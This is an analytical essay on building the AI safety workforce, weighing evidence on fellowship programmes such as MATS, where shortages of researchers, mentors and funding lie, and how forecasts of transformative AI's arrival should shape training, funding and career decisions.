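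Neel Nanda, now a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly accepted a job there. He credits a call with 80,000 Hours with making an AI safety career seem realistic and connecting him with people in the field. Hobbhahn says Apollo would not exist without MATS. These stories are plausible, but neither man can know what he would have done without that help, and Bergal says she picked the stories to some extent.

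Thomas-Walters looked for better evidence in the published results of 17 training programmes. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave the response rate for the surveys behind their claims. MATS was among the most open, but 30% of its alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and she suspects that people this motivated might have entered the field another way.

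She argues that a placement makes the field larger only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer would not have filled the job with somebody equally good. When the second condition fails, the programme changes who does the job without adding a researcher. Programmes mostly study the first condition, by asking their own participants, and none of the 17 had published anything on the second.

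Kidd replied that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into the field sooner, including people who would have joined eventually. In an earlier survey of MATS alumni, 10% said that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Bringing someone into the field sooner is valuable, but much less so than adding a whole career. Suppose that AI arrives ten years after a fellowship, that 20% of the fellows would never have joined without it, and that the rest would have joined a year later. The fellowship then adds 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8 years of work per fellow, rather than the ten years it would get if it were credited with everything the fellows do. If AI arrives after three years, the fellowship adds 1.4 years out of three. Joining a year sooner therefore makes up a larger share of a programme's value when AI arrives earlier.

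Thomas-Walters proposes estimating a programme's effect by comparing applicants who scored just above its cut-off with those who scored just below, since the two groups are probably about equally able. If 60% of the people just above the cut-off were working in AI safety 18 months later, compared with 45% of those just below, the programme would probably account for most of the 15-point difference. A programme could do this cheaply with old records and public career information, without changing whom it admits, although it would need to deal with applicants' consent. Most cohorts are too small to give a clear answer, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

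One commenter, who has worked with the training programme ML4Good, objected that a comparison at the cut-off would miss what matters most, because the programme runs mainly for its best three participants out of 15, who are nowhere near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters answered a similar objection by saying that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Nobody yet knows which effect is larger. Funders could still use the comparison to decide whether to pay for ten more places, which is the decision they usually face.

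Recruitment can also do harm. Bergal accepts that it might spread distorted versions of the arguments or give influence to people who misuse it. Some people who train for safety work end up making AI more capable instead. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the fellows in his data worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. A commenter on Bergal's post argued that early efforts to interest people in existential risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, in which case capacity-building may have done more harm than good so far. Others replied that if those companies count as a harm of capacity-building, the whole movement to prevent AI catastrophe must count as a benefit. This historical question may never have a clear answer, but it matters little when deciding on another year of fellowships, because AI companies now attract so much money and talent that a few dozen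 extra recruits would speed them up very little.

### A trainee and a fixed deadline

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how lead time affects whether a mentor should take on a trainee. A mentor spends a quarter of a year on the training. Spread over two years, that is about five hours a week. The trainee stays in the field with probability 0.5, and after two years produces half as much as the mentor. If transformative AI arrives T years after the training starts, and T is at least 2, the expected return in years of the mentor's work is

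0.5 × 0.5 × (T − 2) = 0.25 × (T − 2).

Training takes 0.25 mentor-years. It therefore returns nothing if T is 2, as much time as it took if T is 3, and eight times as much if T is 10.

The two-year delay is close to the 21 months that the software engineer would need. The 50% chance of staying is lower than the 80% reported for past fellows, but those fellows had already shown some commitment when they were selected. At 80% the return would be 0.4 × (T − 2), which breaks even after about two years and eight months. The return at ten years is much larger if the trainee is more productive or more likely to stay, but no trainee can make up for the time spent training them before the training is over.

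Two changes to the assumptions delay the break-even date much more. If half of the trainees who stay would have joined and become just as productive without the mentor's help, the return halves. If trainees need four years to become useful, T − 4 replaces T − 2.

| Assumptions | Breaks even at | Return at T = 5 | Return at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3 years | 3 times the cost | 8 times |
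| Half would have joined anyway | 4 years | 1.5 times | 4 times |
| Four years to become useful | 5 years | Equal to the cost | 6 times |
| Both changes | 6 years | Half the cost | 3 times |

The example treats a year of research as equally valuable whenever it happens. It also leaves out the people the trainee might later train. They would add little if AI arrived in five years, but they could add a good deal over ten, because a trainee who became a mentor after four years would still have time to train others.

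## Whether willing researchers are scarce

The mentor in that example had no trouble finding a trainee, and most real mentors in AI safety wouldn't either. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of MATS, which made about 120 offers. Yet employers say they cannot find staff. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, thinks AI safety research lacks people far more than it lacks money. Relaying a Business Insider article, 金融界 reports in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) that METR had 35 staff and offered salaries of up to $503,000. Barnes said METR could raise the money to grow to many times that size.

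Both accounts can be accurate, because a field may lack willing people, capable people, funded jobs, or senior people to lead and train the rest. Each shortage has different signs and needs a different remedy.

| What is short | What one would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Willing people | Few apply, even for well-paid and widely advertised jobs | Recruitment, better pay |
| Able people | Many apply, but few pass tests of the work, so jobs stay open | Training, better tests |
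| Posts and money | Employers turn away people who pass, and fellows go from one fellowship to the next | Funding, new organisations |
| Senior people | Junior places fill at once, while jobs for leads and managers stay open | Hiring from other fields, freeing mentors' time |

Hiring results can mislead about whether researchers are scarce. A job may attract 600 applicants, most of whom let a chatbot write the application and couldn't do the work. An employer whose test measures the wrong skill may also wrongly conclude that hardly anyone can do the job.

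### What the application figures show

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviews the evidence on all four shortages. In late April 2026 she gathered the posts and documents she could find on hiring and training from roughly the previous three years. She also drew on five interviews with senior operations professionals and talked to several other people in the field. She had been around AI safety for only four months when she published, and she warns that much of her material comes from a few organisations that publish a lot, especially MATS and Coefficient Giving.

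In unpublished research, Żurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She also expected 2,000 to 2,500 fellows to finish in 2026. Both can be true if people apply to many programmes. Suppose that 10,000 people each apply to the same eight programmes, which have 2,400 places in total. The programmes receive 80,000 applications and accept 3% of them, but 24% of the people get a place, as long as nobody takes two. So the field may turn away far fewer than 97% of the people who want to enter it.

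The AI safety field still turns away many more people than it would if willing researchers were scarce. MATS accepted a third of its applicants in summer 2022 and about 5% in summer 2026. The forum post *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) assumes the same surplus and offers template letters that direct rejected applicants to other opportunities.

It is harder to tell how many of the rejected applicants could do the work. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection process, in which a language model graded the early stages and mentors or their teams ranked the roughly 600 people who reached the last one. Besides the 120 offers, MATS put about 63 people on a waiting list. If they were nearly as good as those who got in, MATS could have taken about 50% more fellows with little loss of quality, given enough mentors and money.

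Other able people probably miss out by chance. In three cohorts, applicants with high scores on a coding test were more likely to get into MATS, but the scores had no relation to how mentors later rated the fellows. In separate cohorts, applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in those ratings. These relationships are weak partly because mentors rated only people who had passed the screen. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, though very few short people become professionals. The scores do identify weak candidates, since the bottom tenth or so of MATS's finalists hardly ever appealed to any mentor, but they are much less useful for choosing between good ones.

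Expert ratings can also be wrong. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior safety researchers on a ten-point scale and later revisited the ratings. The average hardly changed, but individual ratings typically moved by about a point. The two people who did best had started out as "somewhat above average" and "below average".

Żurek reports that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. This may be because able people are scarce. But if selectors can't reliably tell good candidates from very good ones, some places are empty because of the standard they set. A programme could fill a few of these with people just below the cut-off to see how they do.

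### How many fellows find work

The usual placement figure, 80% of fellows, comes from MATS and from Clay's rough count. LASR Labs, which runs a research programme, reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to AI safety or security work, while the Talos Fellowship reports 70% (58 of 83). Thomas-Walters found the LASR figure only in recruitment posts and the Talos figure only in an appeal for donations. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, more than 40% of Anthropic's first fellows joined the company full-time, and many others found full-time safety jobs elsewhere.

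A rate of 80% is very unlikely to hold for everyone who finishes a fellowship. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish in 2026, 80% of them is 1,600 to 2,000. Kidd estimates that the whole field is 2,000 to 4,000 full-time equivalents, so giving them all new full-time jobs would require it to grow by at least 40% in a year, and it might have to double. Some fellows will replace people who leave, and others already had jobs, but the specialist organisations have been growing by only about 25% to 40% a year.

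The most likely explanation is that less famous programmes place fewer of their fellows, and that some of those counted as placed are in temporary positions, such as a second fellowship. Żurek also thinks the overall share could well be below 80%, particularly for short or remote programmes. Willing junior applicants are plentiful, then, and the shortage seems to be of posts and supervisors for them.

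### Jobs that stay open

Senior jobs are harder to fill. Żurek says research managers, who plan and supervise other people's projects, are especially hard to find. A good one need not be an excellent researcher, so some people who now aim for research jobs might achieve more in management. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body, listed eight jobs on its *Current openings* page, including research director, engineering lead, workstream lead and senior software engineer. Several of the others only invited expressions of interest. This is one employer in one month, but it fits what hiring managers have told MATS.

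Even here, willingness may not be the main obstacle. MATS accepted everyone who offered to mentor in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who offered for its winter 2026 programme. Many more people are willing to mentor than MATS thinks suitable or has room for.

Żurek counts roughly 15 to 20 policy fellowships and guesses that they produce several hundred fellows a year. Most have plenty of applicants, but at least a few took fewer people than they could have. Part of the difficulty is that the jobs are often in Washington or Brussels, and a government post may require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. Żurek found very little recent public information on what policy organisations need, and she is less sure about policy than about any other area.

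Security experts are in demand as well. Żurek reports that nearly half of the AI companies' positions on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, but that few programmes train people for such work. That has begun to change. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, lists two new programmes in November. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive is for technical people moving into policy.

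The clearest shortage of willing people is in the jobs that keep the field running. University organisers are well placed to run training programmes, but Żurek says most of them want to be researchers, partly because technical jobs pay better. Grantmakers are also scarce. She cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants, which total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Good opportunities go unfunded because nobody has time to assess them. Someone senior enough to judge the proposals well can usually do valuable work elsewhere, so funders often hire people early in their careers.

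For operations jobs, such as running finance, hiring or events, hundreds of people may apply without the employer finding anyone it wants. Żurek describes a choice between junior people who care about the mission and senior people who don't. One reader objected to her claim that there are almost no groups of experienced field-builders outside AI safety to recruit from. The Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, has about four million members and chapters in every state, and labour, religious and voter-registration movements also employ organisers. Żurek had already told another commenter that such people exist but are hard to find, because they have no common job title or professional community. The objection is still strong, at least for jobs that newcomers could learn within a few months, because people whom employers don't know how to find may still be willing to do the work.

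Experienced people from other industries are applying. One organisation had 670 applications for a single special-projects job. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Of 18 experienced professionals interviewed about trying to move into AI safety, seven said they had reached a point where they couldn't justify investing more in the attempt. Most of the 18 had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, so the interviews can't show how common this is. Employers have some reason for caution, since one found that candidates with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. But an employer that leaves a job open for eight months loses eight months of work, and should weigh that against the harm a bad hire might do.

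It is harder to tell whether people willing to specialise in the moral status of AI systems or in space law are scarce. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, by 80,000 Hours, lists both subjects as "emerging priorities", separate from core problems such as loss of control. A small new field could have few specialists because people are unwilling to join it or because it has few jobs. The number of qualified applicants for each paid place would help to show which explanation is right. If 100 capable philosophers apply for five places on digital minds, the field needs more places, but if only three apply, it needs to persuade more philosophers to join.

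### What it takes to move an established scientist

Training a mentor takes years, so a field short of senior people might prefer to attract them from other subjects. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how hard that is by studying competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside money for narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. Each competition offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Myers compared each topic with what scientists had already published, and looked at who applied.

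Scientists applied for funding mainly when the topic was close to their existing work. More money attracted more applicants, but it mattered much less than closeness to the topic. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

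Myers then estimated the cost of a change of direction from how scientists traded off possible grant money against how far they would have to move from their current research. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), he estimates that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million before changing their research by 30%. Changes of that size are common in his data, but the sum is far larger than any of the NIH's usual grants. In an earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he says a "qualitatively small" change requires four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

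To see whether the grants had any effect, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and more of it was on the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. That would disappoint a funder who wants to build a permanent field, but it would matter less to one who expects transformative AI within five years.

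The $4 million figure doesn't apply directly to AI safety, because the grant money pays for a laboratory's staff and equipment as well as compensating the scientist for changing subject. The biomedical scientists in the data also have highly specialised training, so a mathematician who needs only a laptop may find it easier to switch. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra expense.

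Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change the focus of their laboratory. Anthropic's Residency, open for applications until 22 November 2026, now offers something close to that for individuals. It is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into work on transformative AI. They need no background in machine learning, and they get a mentor and time for self-study. Placements last from six weeks to six months and pay the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, so each costs between about $40,000 and $250,000 in pay. This is lower than Myers's estimate partly because these applicants already want to move. Each of them also takes up some of a mentor's time, which money can't easily replace.

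The further scientists move from their past focus, the less impact their new work tends to have. Researchers call this the "pivot penalty" and have measured it across science and technology by comparing scientists' new work with their earlier work. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer praised the data but thought the study neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the pattern.

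The penalty is probably smaller in a young field, where newcomers have less to catch up on. Anthropic points out that many of today's senior AI researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists. But we see only the people who switched successfully, since those who failed have gone back to their old subjects. The penalty and Myers's results are reasons to start with people whose work is already close, such as computer security experts to protect models, or arms-control verification specialists to work on treaties.

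### When more money only raises pay

When few people can do a job, employers who get more money will compete for the same people. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee used national survey data on pay and found that US government research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, especially in defence-related occupations such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending is salaries, so much of the extra money went to paying the same researchers more. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30% to 50% too high.

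This is because technical training takes a long time, as Postrel explains in *Rerouting the Pork Barrel*. Journalists and lawyers can't become electrical engineers just because the pay has gone up.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which a workforce grows when pay rises by 1%. If the elasticity is ε, then for small changes the share of extra salary money that buys more researchers is

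ε / (1 + ε),

and the rest goes into higher pay. Suppose that ε is 0.5 for experienced safety researchers. A 10% larger salary budget then buys about 3% more of them and raises their pay by about 7%. If ε is 4 for junior researchers, the same increase buys 8% more people and raises pay by only 2%. These elasticities are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. MATS wouldn't need a higher stipend to fill more junior places, whereas METR has trouble growing even at $503,000.

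A later study is more encouraging. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen followed government-funded research across the rich countries of the OECD for 23 years. ITIF (2021), an American think tank, reports that each extra dollar of US government money for defence research led to about 52 cents more of other research spending, whereas Goolsbee had argued that government money would crowd out private research. The three economists also found that research employment rose, according to The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, so the extra spending did not all go into pay. The longer period may explain part of the difference, because students have time to train for the jobs that new money creates in 23 years but mostly not in three. People can also move between industries, so one industry can add researchers without the country having any more of them. Likewise, METR adds a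 researcher to AI safety when it hires someone from a bank, or from a team that makes AI more capable, but not when it outbids another safety organisation.

Funding that arrives suddenly is the most likely to end up raising pay. The NIH's budget grew from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a rise of 66% after inflation. It was then nearly frozen, so it shrank in real terms. Issues in Science and Technology's *Be Careful What You Wish For* concludes that steady growth is generally more efficient than a surge, because rapid expansion pushes up costs. AI safety may face a similar surge. Żurek thinks that if Anthropic went public, the field would probably receive far more money than it is ready to manage. If funders spent it all quickly on the same few hundred senior people, those people would become richer and the field would hardly grow.

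AI companies push up pay for people with the same skills. About 10% of MATS alumni work on making AI more capable, which is higher than Clay's 4.5%. The two figures use different definitions of that work, but under either one, most fellows have not moved into it. Those fellows had chosen to apply to safety programmes, though, so an engineer who has never shown interest in safety would probably be harder to persuade.

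Many people inside the companies are at least worried. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI laboratories signed an open letter warning that AI might be developing faster than humans can control it, as 金融界 also reports. Signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, so most of the signers may not intend to move. But if even 5% took safety jobs, that would be 65 people, nearly twice METR's staff, and they would need much less technical training than students would.

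### How the shortage affects what people should do

Which kind of capacity-building is useful depends on what limits the field's growth. Suppose that in one year 1,000 able people want to enter the field, mentors can supervise 300 of them, and employers have the money to hire 200. Doubling the number of applicants would still lead to 200 hires, but funding 50 more jobs would raise that to 250. Once there are 300 jobs, mentors become the limit, and funding more junior posts would add nobody.

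Extra applicants can still improve the quality of those who get in, if employers can recognise the better ones. Suppose the strength of an application correlates at 0.5 with ability. If employers hire 200 of 1,000 applicants, the average recruit is more able than about 76% of applicants. If they hire 200 of 2,000, and the newcomers are as good as the rest, that rises to about 81%. This is a modest gain for a campaign that has to find another 1,000 able people.

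Scarcity also affects who should leave safety research for another question. Normally, a junior researcher whose year of safety work is worth 10 units should not leave it for an urgent question worth 6. But suppose an equally well-trained applicant is waiting, could do 9 units of the same work, and would otherwise spend the year on something of no value by this measure. If the first researcher switches and the applicant takes over, the total is 15 units (6 + 9), compared with 10 if the first researcher stays.

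Nobody on a waiting list can replace a senior researcher in this way. Suppose a senior researcher does 10 units of work and supervises two fellows who do 5 units each. If that researcher leaves for the same urgent question, safety research could lose up to 20 units in exchange for 6. The advice to put safety first is therefore strongest for people who can lead a project or train others, and much weaker for the hundreds of capable juniors whom fellowships reject.

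Those juniors would still need supervision. If an alignment mentor spends a day a week supervising a project on space treaties, alignment research loses that day, even if the person doing the project would never have worked on alignment. A law professor could supervise the project without taking time from alignment, but one of the field's 30 to 60 grantmakers might still have to read the proposal.

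## How timelines and supply change the balance

A day that a mentor spends on a newcomer is probably wasted if transformative AI is two years away, but may be one of the most useful days of the mentor's year if it is 15 years away. Forecasters disagree about the date by decades, so whoever assigns scarce researchers must do so without knowing how much time is left.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting different events. In March 2026, Ord published his forecast along with one by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of early dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a panel the institute surveyed in April and May. The panel includes superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events.

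| Forecaster | Event | Median date | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 80% chance of arriving in 3 to 100 years |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% chance of arriving between 2027 and some time after 2050 |
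| The institute's experts | AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 | 50% chance of arriving between 2039 and 2065 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047 | Not given |

The institute's dates assume that such AI will exist before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The overall chance of such AI is therefore roughly 40% by 2050 and 20% by 2039. The institute also asked when most of the panel would agree that such AI exists, which might be some time after a company builds it. The standard is also high, since an AI system that could replace every scientist and programmer but not family therapists would fail the panel's test, though it would probably pass Ord's.

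These forecasts all came before November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who belongs to this group, had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, so Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is out of date.

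Other forecasters moved in the same direction. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought called the findings a strong reason to expect AI to automate AI research sooner. Mowshowitz writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

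In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. METR studied the automation of AI research, but an AI system could be the world's best AI researcher and still lack the data it needs to match top experts in other fields. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If such a system has a 75% chance of matching experts in all other fields by the end of that year, the chance of both is about 53%. If it has only a 20% chance, the chance of both is 14%. METR's evidence can justify raising the 70%, but it can't be used to choose between 75% and 20%.

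The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If the chance of arrival before 2028 is 50% without such a slowdown, a 30% chance that governments or companies will impose a delay lasting beyond 2027 lowers it to 35%.

Forecasts have changed so often that a plan based on any one of them is fragile. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that only one of the public forecasters it tracks moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. In August the AI Futures Project reported little further change, and in November its forecasts jumped. A mentor who adopted each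 new forecast would have had reason to reconsider a two-year training plan several times in its first year.

The recent record of AI forecasts suggests that the institute's panel may be underestimating how fast AI will progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, found by its AI agents. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far.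 The panel's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so forecasting errors about mathematics may not show how far off the panel's dates for AGI are.

One way to use such different forecasts is to average them. Suppose someone trusts Lifland's group, Ord and the institute's experts equally, and takes their forecasts to imply a 50%, 5% and 1% chance of arrival before 2028. The average is about 19%, nearly all of it from Lifland's group. The figure is rough because the forecasts are for slightly different milestones, but someone who uses it has to prepare for arrival as early as next year and as late as the 2040s.

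### Projects that take years

Ord recommends this kind of spread. He argues that people from many fields disagree about the date, that most of them give wide ranges, and that nobody is in a good position to say who is right. In March, Kokotajlo's forecast put a 28% chance on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later terms. By that forecast, someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one. Ord also warns against waiting for better forecasts, because he expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI has almost arrived.

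Ord's main example is writing a book. After *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, writing, publisher's delays and a year or more for readers to take it up. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time, which reduces the book's expected value to 80% of what it would be without that risk. The book is still the better choice if, before that reduction, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as the best quick project.

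The same reasoning applies to a doctorate, a new organisation, a new research field or a promising student who needs training. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. This is plausible if, as he thinks, people's best options are often several times better than their next best.

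The discount is only as accurate as the forecast it is based on. If the chance of arrival within five years is 60%, the book keeps 40% of its value, so before the discount it has to be 2.5 times as valuable as the quick project to match it.

Ord's figure also suits projects that deliver their benefits all at once, but many of his examples deliver them gradually. Suppose a doctorate takes five years and then allows one unit of good work a year for up to 20 years. There is a 20% chance that AI arrives before the student finishes, a 30% chance that it arrives five years after the student finishes, and a 50% chance that the student gets all 20 working years. The expected value is 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 20, or 11.5 units. That is 58% of the 20 units the doctorate would be worth if AI never interrupted it, even though the chance of finishing in time is 80%.

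Ord's success stories need some caution too. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to start the field of AI governance, where hundreds of people now work. These projects show how much slow growth can achieve, but they had a decade or more to grow, and Ord doesn't compare them with projects that began at the same time and failed.

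If AI arrives late, it will arrive in a different world. Ord points out that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did not exist nine years before he wrote. By 2035 other companies may lead the industry, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters want from AI policy. Someone training a policy researcher for 2035 should therefore spend more time on how governments make decisions than on which officials matter this year. Ord would also avoid statements that will discredit the field if AI takes longer than expected.

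### The case for preparing for an early date

Many people who think AI could arrive at a wide range of dates still think most researchers should prepare for an early one. One reason, from Cotton-Barratt's models, is that each person's work makes more difference if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem. The danger may also be greater, because there will have been less time to prepare. Work for an early arrival is also easier to aim well, since today's leading companies, technical methods and political leaders will probably still be the ones that matter.

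Another argument for preparing for transformative AI to arrive early is that the work transfers better. A researcher who learns to catch an AI agent hiding its mistakes will still have some useful methods, software and colleagues if transformative AI takes until 2040, whereas a plan for the AI industry of 2040 would be of little use in 2028.

Suppose a project for early arrival is worth 10 units if AI comes early, and one for late arrival is worth 8 if it comes late. If each is worthless in the other case, the early project is better whenever the chance of early arrival exceeds 44%. If the early project is instead worth 4 units when AI comes late, and the late project is worth 1 when AI comes early, the threshold falls to 31%. The early project can then be the better choice even if late arrival is more than twice as likely as early arrival.

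Ord accepts part of this. He thinks safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. He would like governments, academics and civil society to prepare much more for early arrival. But he thinks people who already specialise in AI risk focus heavily on early arrival, and may even be betting on it, though he admits it is hard to know what the whole field is working on. If he is right, preparation for late arrival may now be more neglected than preparation for early arrival, even though the problem as a whole will probably be less neglected later.

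The argument from leverage can be extended by looking at when the important decisions will be made, rather than when AI will pass some threshold. Governments and companies have already made some of these decisions, and others will come after transformative AI, when people decide how to use it. Suppose a policy adviser could take a two-year course that would make each later year of work 50% more productive, and that 30% of the decisions the adviser might influence fall in the next two years and 70% after that. If each percent of the decisions is worth one point, an adviser who works straight through scores 100, while one who takes the course misses the first 30 points but scores 105 (70 × 1.5) on the rest.

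Now suppose the adviser can influence each early decision three times as much, because few other people are working on them. Working straight through then scores 3 × 30 + 70, or 160, while taking the course still scores 105, so the course goes from modestly better to much worse. The multiplier of three is a guess, as such multipliers usually are, and at 1.2 the two options would be almost equal.

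University groups have already tried to act on forecasts of short AI timelines. *Advice for AI safety university group organizers*, from early 2025, recommended prioritizing graduate students and skilled researchers who could have an impact within two to three years. It also suggested selective courses, small gatherings and more attention to governance. It said that technically skilled students who could not contribute to technical safety within three years might move to governance, where they would have less to learn before reaching the forefront of the field.

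The advice relied partly on an old forecast by Kokotajlo of when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. He put the chance at 19% for 2025, 19% for 2026 and 12% for 2027, so his median was 2027. No AI system can do this yet, and 2026 is nearly over. With no other new evidence, removing those two years and rescaling the rest would move the median to 2032, a substantial change for a group deciding whether to recruit first-year students.

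A commenter questioned the preference for graduate students even on the original forecast. People without much experience have often done some of the best work in AI safety, and the commenter expected undergraduates to look more promising in many cases with only two years to prepare. The organisers also sensibly advised each group to keep written instructions and train successors, partly because timelines might turn out longer than expected. This takes little time compared with restarting a group that has shut down.

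### Different dates for different people

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines leverage in more detail by comparing three scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Like MacAskill and Assadi's argument against Maxipok, it separates reducing the chance of an AI takeover from improving the future if no takeover happens.

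The benefit of making an AI takeover less likely is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Preventing a takeover therefore does less good if AI arrives early and the future would then be much worse for other reasons. People who favour early work usually consider only the size of the reduction in risk.

Two researchers, whom the note calls Mia and Will, estimated how good the future would be in each scenario. They assumed that nearly all its expected value comes from the chance of a future close to the best possible one. They broke this chance into four steps and estimated the chance of passing each, given no takeover and success at the earlier steps. Each cell of the table gives Mia's estimate first, then Will's.

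| Step | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid control by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80.1% | 80%, 86.5% | 75%, 80.1% |
| Avoid other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97%, 98.5% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 95.5% |
| Give power to enough people with good enough values | 57%, 16.0% | 65%, 19.5% | 55%, 13.7% |
| Avoid failures of moral reflection or of bargaining between groups | 50%, 34.5% | 55%, 41.6% | 40%, 40.1% |
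| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

The value of the future, calculated by multiplying the four chances, is highest for 2035 on both sets of estimates. In 2027 the main problem is extreme concentration of power, since rapid change could put one company or government far ahead of everyone else. By 2045 the main problem is that China or another authoritarian state is more likely to lead.

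Mia's value for 2035 is 1.29 times the value for 2027, and Will's is 1.54 times. If a safety team could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario, it would have to reduce it by 1.29 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good on Mia's estimates, or by 1.54 points on Will's. Will is far more pessimistic than Mia about the future in every scenario, but the ratio depends only on how each person's scenarios compare with each other.

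The ratios don't account for how likely each date is. If 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, the team needs to achieve 2.6 to 3.1 times as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one to justify preparing for 2027. If 2027 is twice as likely, the team needs to achieve about 0.65 to 0.77 times as much. The new forecasts in November therefore matter more to a team's choice than the difference between Mia's estimates and Will's.

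Forethought tentatively advises experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once to concentrate on early scenarios, where they can probably reduce the risk by enough to make up for the lower value of the future in those scenarios. Its advice to new trainees is different because they can't reduce the early risk by that much, since they would spend most of the time before the end of 2027 in training.

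Funders should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives closer to 2035. If it arrives in 2027, there will be plenty of money but too few people to use it well, and new organisations will have no time to grow. With eight more years, a funder could pay for new research centres and train people to run them. Slower progress might also leave a longer period in which AI systems can do safety research under human control, and a funder could pay to run far more of these systems than it could hire human researchers.

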